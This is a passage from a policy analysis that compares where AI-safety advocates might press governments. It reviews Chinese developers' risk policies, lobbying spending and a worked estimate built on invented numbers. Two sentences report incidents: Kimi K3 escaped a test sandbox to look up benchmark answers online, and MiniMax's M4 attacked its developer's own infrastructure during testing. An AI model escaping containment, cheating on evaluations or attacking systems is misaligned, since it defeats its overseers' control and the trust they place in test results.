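of the improvement since K3. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

Moonshot looks better when compared with its rivals. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, Moonshot would have given the public a more capable hacking tool than DeepSeek's. A change to the training is also harder to undo than a filter, although someone with suitable data and enough computing power could teach the model some of what it missed.

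No public evidence shows that any government demanded the change. China's draft export controls, which would ban exporting technology for generating malware, came out a week before the launch. That left very little time to retrain a model of this size, so Moonshot had probably decided on the cuts earlier. It could have known what officials were planning, but the reports on the July meeting don't name it among the companies present.

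Moonshot was also under American pressure. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips and of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. These complaints were not about hacking ability, but the threat of sanctions gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible. An incident in August had also given it a warning, when K3 escaped from an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

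This is one of the few publicly known cases of a developer changing its training to reduce a severe risk. There is no sign that a law required the change, so an advocate can't confidently credit it to any venue.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax add their own limits

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy. It requires separate approvals for running a model on the company's servers and for releasing its weights, so a model can be approved for one but not the other. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model already available and with leading closed models. This is a sensible way to judge how much danger a model adds, but it becomes more permissive whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

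DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. These closely match the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. This may be a small Brussels effect, but the policy also draws on a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so any European ideas may have arrived through Chinese researchers.

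MiniMax went further five days later. During testing, its M4 model had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and plans to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). Anthropic had made a similar choice with Mythos in April. DeepSeek and MiniMax are the two companies reported to have registered under the export rules. That would be consistent with officials privately requiring these precautions as a condition of approval, but no public evidence establishes that they did.

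### How outsiders can take part

Foreign groups can't campaign in China as they might in California. Under a law in force since 2017, foreign non-profits must register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or work temporarily through a Chinese partner. The law also bars them from political activities. Chinese citizens face limits too. Webster describes several layers of identity checks and surveillance on the platforms that reach large audiences, which make attempts to mobilise people easy to trace, so a campaign could put its local supporters at risk.

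Technical work is more welcome. Concordia AI tests Chinese models and publishes the results, and its July forum in Shanghai included Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers such as Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. DeepSeek's use of the Concordia framework is the best evidence that technical work can influence a company's written policy. A foreign researcher could, for example, contribute a better test for biological risks and let a Chinese partner present it to developers.

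Outsiders can also try to influence the rules while they are still drafts. The Commerce Ministry invited public comments on its export controls for a month. Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model AI laws, and an article in one of them could later appear in national legislation. Comments from abroad are likely to carry less weight than those from a Chinese university or company.

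The two governments also have official channels. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents. Neither side agreed to slow down. China's foreign ministry had called American proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering", and state media saw a "Cold War playbook" in them. Advocates who want Beijing to listen would therefore do better to start with incident reporting or tests for loss of control than with a pause.

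### Does pressure on Western developers hand the lead to China?

President Trump has argued that efforts to constrain AI would benefit only China. This would be true only if safety rules slowed American developers by more than their current lead while Chinese developers kept up their pace.

Good evidence would be a Chinese model overtaking an American one delayed by a safety rule, or customers switching during a delay and not coming back. The June order is the closest thing to a test. While Anthropic's two best models were offline, people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2. But Anthropic's models were fully back within three weeks, and there is no public evidence that many customers left permanently.

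Open models have been catching up. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025, before narrowing to the four to seven months that Britain's AISI found. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason the gap narrowed, though Trump's argument might suggest it, because American developers faced few binding safety rules for most of that period.

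The lead is about six months, so the length of a delay matters a great deal. The 18 days of controls in June were about a tenth of that lead, and Anthropic could keep training during them. Incident reports and audits should take even less time. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next would be more serious. Two waits of 90 days could use up the entire lead if no other work continued, though in practice developers would keep working with their older models. A month may also matter more than it used to. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed K3 was six months behind, but added that "the months are denser now".

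Chinese developers might slow down if American developers did, because they learn partly by following the Americans. If Moonshot trained on Fable's answers, as the White House alleges, holding back an American model would also deprive Chinese companies of training data. Some safety rules protect the American lead directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and stealing weights is one of the quickest ways a rival could catch up.

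The argument is strongest against a long pause that binds only American companies. It is much weaker against testing, security and reporting rules, especially now that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax have accepted some limits of their own.

The small gap limits what American rules can achieve against misuse. If a Californian developer withholds a model that hackers could use to do harm, an open model of similar ability may arrive about half a year later. Software companies and hospitals can use that time to repair their systems, but they can't count on much more. Loss of control is different because the most capable model can be dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone releases it. Chinese experts told Webster they expect the Americans to run into such problems first. A rule on internal testing in California could prevent an accident there even if no Chinese company adopted it.

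## Comparing the venues and choosing between them: a worked example

An advocacy group can't press every government at once, so it needs a way to compare them. The table covers the AI cases and leaves out chemicals and airline emissions, which involved no AI developer. For laws, "time taken" runs from the first formal proposal to the first legal duty. For orders, it runs from the order to the developer's response.

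| Case and demand | What developers changed | Where | Did the government cause it? | Time taken | Frontier developers affected | Did it last, and who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT order: explain and justify the use of personal data | Notices, and an opt-out from training | Mostly Europe | Almost certainly | Four weeks | One | A court annulled the later fine; only new EU law can change the GDPR |
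| EU AI Act: assess, reduce and report severe risks | Documents and one incident report | Mostly sent to Brussels | Probably | Over four years | Most that sell in Europe | In force; needs new EU law |
| California's SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Documents | Published for everyone | Yes for the documents, less clearly for the practices | Two years, counting the vetoed bill | The largest American ones | In force; California or Congress |
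| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: keep foreigners out | 18 days of restrictions and a stricter filter | Worldwide | Almost certainly | Hours | One | The filter outlasted the order; officials can reverse an order in a day |
| US request on GPT-5.6: limit the launch | A 12-day delay | Worldwide | OpenAI said so | Unknown | One | Over; officials |
| US chip controls: keep advanced chips from China | Less computing power, no known safety change | China | Largely | Weeks | All the Chinese ones | Officials have loosened and tightened them repeatedly |
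| Dutch machine controls: keep advanced tools from China | Fewer good Chinese chips, no known safety change | China | Yes, under American pressure | Eight months after the American controls | All the Chinese ones, indirectly | In force; Dutch ministers, if Washington lets them |
| British testing: voluntary access | Repaired safeguards | Worldwide | It found the flaws, but developers wanted the help | Varies | At least two | Developers can end access at any time |
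| China's content rules: political conformity | Training | Wherever people download the models | Yes | Four months | All that serve the Chinese public | In force; anyone can retrain an open model |

Officials who could act alone got results fastest, usually from one company at a time, and could reverse their decisions just as fast. Legislatures took years and reached many more developers, but have so far obtained mostly paperwork from them. China's content rules show that a government can change how developers train their models. No government outside China is publicly known to have done so to reduce a severe risk. These conclusions rest on only nine cases, so one new law or court ruling could change them.

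### What developers did without being told

Some pressure on developers comes from their own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that later reached 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signatories include company leaders as well as workers, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They ask nothing of their companies, arguing that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The letter is still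 useful evidence for an advocacy group, because many people who could slow a developer from the inside think they need the US government's help.

In November Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In his essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

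Forecasters think the delay bought very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly understates the effect. Taking the middle of that range,

2.5 ÷ 42 ≈ 6%

of the delay turns into extra time. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so when pretraining starts it can use better methods and catch up.

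A waiting period could do more because it would apply to every new model. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to research how to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

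Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They say the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

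These estimates measure time, but Anthropic delayed mainly for security and alignment. If six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the weights, the delay could be well worth it even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

It is hard to know how much governments influenced the decision. No law required it, but by then Anthropic had been through the June order, received questions from Brussels and watched California sue OpenAI. It had also gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, which gave it a reason to look responsible to investors. If a law later requires a similar delay, it will deserve less credit for Anthropic's behaviour than for the behaviour of competitors that haven't tried one.

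### What the other side spends

A small group also has to consider who else is lobbying. In Washington, lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

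These totals include some spending in favor of safety rules, since Anthropic lobbies for some of them. Election spending also shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

In 2026, two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

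The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Despite that support, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future. Because the sums are so large and the results so uncertain, a group with a few million dollars has little reason to spend it on these races.

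Much of the money on the safety side comes from a frontier developer or its executives. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it is spent on elections, according to Sledge. Advocates who rely on this money may find it harder to ask for rules that Anthropic opposes, such as a general pause.

The tech industry also spends heavily in Sacramento. It spent $39 million on influencing Californian politics in 2025 (CalMatters, *big tech spends big in california*, 2026), while TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy. In the 2026 legislative elections, Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats (Wolffe, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, 2026). Johnson and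 Kimelman (*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, 2026) calculated that tech interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in those races.

Lobbying spending in Sacramento covers data centres, cryptocurrency and other subjects as well as AI safety, and a single fight can greatly change what a company spends. Route Fifty (2026) reports that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying that covered generative AI and technology funding, down from $10 million the year before, when it was trying to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism.

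The 23 biggest tech spenders in Brussels declare lobbying budgets totalling €73 million a year, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives about €151 million for the whole industry. Both figures come from groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, but they are based on companies' own declarations.

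Access in Brussels is uneven too. Companies and business associations had 69% of meetings with commissioners' closest advisers in 2025, and non-governmental organisations had 16%. At workshops on the Digital Omnibus, the proposal to loosen EU data and AI rules, LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. A technically competent safety group might stand out there, but it would be badly outnumbered.

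There is much less public information about lobbying budgets in The Hague. The obvious opponent there would be ASML, which has close contact with the officials who decide on its export licences.

### A simple estimate

A group can compare venues by multiplying its best guesses about each one:

value per $1 million = change in the chance of a decision × chance of enforcement × share of frontier development covered × size of the change × years it lasts ÷ cost in millions of dollars.

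The first term covers only the difference the group makes. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing without the group and 62% with it, the group contributes two percentage points. An unlikely bill that nobody else is working on can therefore be a better choice than a popular one.

The size of the change is a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means removing all severe risk from the developers covered. A change that affects the product more deeply doesn't necessarily score higher.

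Suppose a group has ten staff and spends $2 million a year. Four of the staff are American, including a former Senate aide, and six are European, including two who are Dutch. The group could spend a year in Sacramento asking California to add outside audits of internal tests to SB 53. It could spend 18 months in Brussels asking the European Commission for guidance that firmly applies the AI Act to internal tests. Two years in Washington might help win a federal law that requires outside testing during training. Or the group could spend a year asking the Dutch government to make exports of ASML's machines conditional on the safety practices of the developers that use the chips those machines make.

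Every input in this table is invented to show how the method works.

| | Sacramento | Brussels | Washington | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a decision | 4% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of enforcement | 60% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Share of frontier development covered | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Size of the change, out of 100 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
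| Cost | $2 million | $3 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Value per $1 million | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.002 |

For Sacramento, the calculation is

0.04 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 × 4 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.34.

The result is only useful for comparing the venues. Sacramento comes first because a year's work costs little there and California already has a law to amend. Washington could produce a much bigger change, but one small group would barely affect whether Congress passes it. The Hague comes last by a long way because the Dutch are very unlikely to try such a condition and couldn't maintain it for long if they did.

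The ranking of the top three could easily change. If Congress overrode California's law after two years instead of four, Sacramento's value would fall to 0.17, below both Brussels and Washington. Sacramento stays ahead of Brussels only if the law lasts more than about 3.2 years.

Washington's value depends heavily on how much the group could raise the chance of a federal law. If it could raise the chance by 2 percentage points instead of 1, Washington's value would double to 0.42 and it would rank first. Washington overtakes Sacramento at 1.6 points. Nobody can estimate their own influence on Congress to within 0.6 percentage points, so the group can't use this method to choose between the two.

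It can still rule out a bad option. If all five guesses above the cost line were twice the true figure, the result would be

2⁵ = 32

times too high. Sacramento is about 140 times better than The Hague in the table, so even an error that large in Sacramento's value would leave The Hague last. A group could reasonably drop the ASML plan after an afternoon with a spreadsheet, then choose among the other three on grounds that the spreadsheet handles badly.

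The inputs also depend on one another. A stronger law would change more but is usually less likely to be enacted, as California's veto of SB 1047 showed. The group should therefore do the calculation for both a weak and a strong request in each place before comparing places.

### What the estimate misses

The formula treats each decision as if it had no effect elsewhere, although New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from SB 53 and a federal draft took its main duties from state laws. The invented inputs give a sense of how much this could matter. Once passed, the Californian amendment would be worth

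0.6 × 0.7 × 10 × 4 = 16.8,

before dividing by cost, and the federal law would be worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 30 × 5 = 84.

If passing the Californian amendment raised the chance of the federal law by 20 percentage points, that effect alone would double the amendment's value. A group in Sacramento should therefore write text that Congress could easily copy, even if a simpler amendment would be enough for California.

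Copying also makes preemption less damaging, because a federal law that overrides California's might keep the audits. The group would then lose a state law but gain a national one. The danger is a federal law that replaces state rules with weaker ones. Lotz reports that Amodei has argued that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A group working in California has good reason to spend some time in Washington defending that principle.

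Backlash works in the other direction, if European rules make American ones harder to pass, as Leicht fears. With the same inputs, the Brussels guidance would be worth 16 once issued. It would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of the federal law by more than

16 ÷ 84 ≈ 19 percentage points.

One piece of guidance seems unlikely to have such a large effect. A recall of an American model or a very large fine might come closer.

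Timing can matter more than any number in the table. The Hugging Face break-in and the chip-smuggling scandal each did more for particular bills than years of ordinary lobbying might have. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends accepting that political interest rises and falls, and preparing proposals for when it rises. Whittlestone also suggests work that serves a government's other goals in the meantime, such as preparing for AI-related emergencies. The invented group could put eight people on its chosen venue and keep two free to draft laws and follow events elsewhere. Those two would seem unproductive in most months, but they might have a bill ready the week after the next accident.

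The estimate also treats the ten staff as interchangeable. The former Senate aide may know which committee staff will write the federal bill, and that alone could push the group past the 1.6% it needs in Washington. Most AI work in Brussels is in English, but a German who can talk to the government in Berlin has an advantage when member states vote. The two Dutch staff would probably achieve more by persuading their government to support strong enforcement in Brussels than by asking it to threaten ASML's customers.

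### Legal limits

The law restricts some of these plans, especially in the United States. An American charity can't support or oppose candidates at all, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. Most charities can choose a clearer test that sets a dollar limit. It allows 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. For a group that spends $2 million, the limit is

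$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000.

If the invented group were a charity, it couldn't have its whole staff lobby for a bill in Sacramento or Washington, because tax rules limit how much a charity can spend on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that limit can go on urging the public to contact legislators. The rules define lobbying as attempts to influence legislation, so balanced research generally doesn't count, nor does asking the Commerce Department to change an export rule. Many groups set up a second organisation that can lobby without a limit, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible.

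Foreign money is a separate problem. Federal law bars foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from spending on American elections at any level, so a European donor can't give to a super PAC. Foreign donors can pay for research and some advocacy, but an American group that tries to influence policy at a foreign organisation's request may have to register as a foreign agent, even if no foreign government is involved. There are exemptions, including one for some people who register as ordinary lobbyists. Working as a registered agent is legal and manageable, but opponents would draw attention to it. The six Europeans should take legal advice before their group accepts a European grant to work on a bill in Congress.

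California requires lobbyists and their employers to register and file regular reports. In Brussels, a group must join the EU's Transparency Register and declare its budget and funders to meet commissioners and senior officials. LobbyControl complains that the register isn't legally binding and contains a lot of inaccurate data. The main burden for a small group that reports honestly is the paperwork.

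### The argument over working in Brussels

People who want to work on AI risk have argued since at least 2022 over whether to build a career in the EU. Supporters originally argued mainly that the EU was writing the first broad AI law, that companies might apply it worldwide, and that few people concerned about advanced AI were working there. By one count in early 2022, the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, had the equivalent of about five full-time people on EU AI policy. Supporters also thought that years spent building contacts and trust in Brussels would put someone in a good position if the risks became urgent.

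Sceptics replied that Europe had few leading developers and played little part in military AI. They worried that its rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earned more there. Some thought EU law would arrive too late to matter if very advanced AI was less than about five years away. Others feared the law would change nothing, like the cookie banners on European websites.

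Donald Trump's re-election divided advocates further. Some thought the EU had become more important because its rules might be the only ones. Others expected fear of American retaliation to weaken those rules. Both were partly right. The duties for frontier models survived, but the Commission has not yet fined anyone under them.

The sceptics' strongest argument against starting a new European law is now the time it would take, because the AI Act took more than four years from proposal to its first duties for these models. That argument is much weaker against enforcing the existing law. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, so one more good evaluator would increase its staff by almost 3%. The worry about helping China also looks weaker, because there is no strong evidence that the Act has delayed any release.

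Nationality often determines an individual's choice of venue. EU institutions normally hire citizens of member states, and most American federal jobs require US citizenship. A Spanish engineer may be choosing between the AI Office and a research group in London, because Congress isn't a realistic option. An American lawyer with friends in Sacramento would probably waste several years by moving to Brussels.
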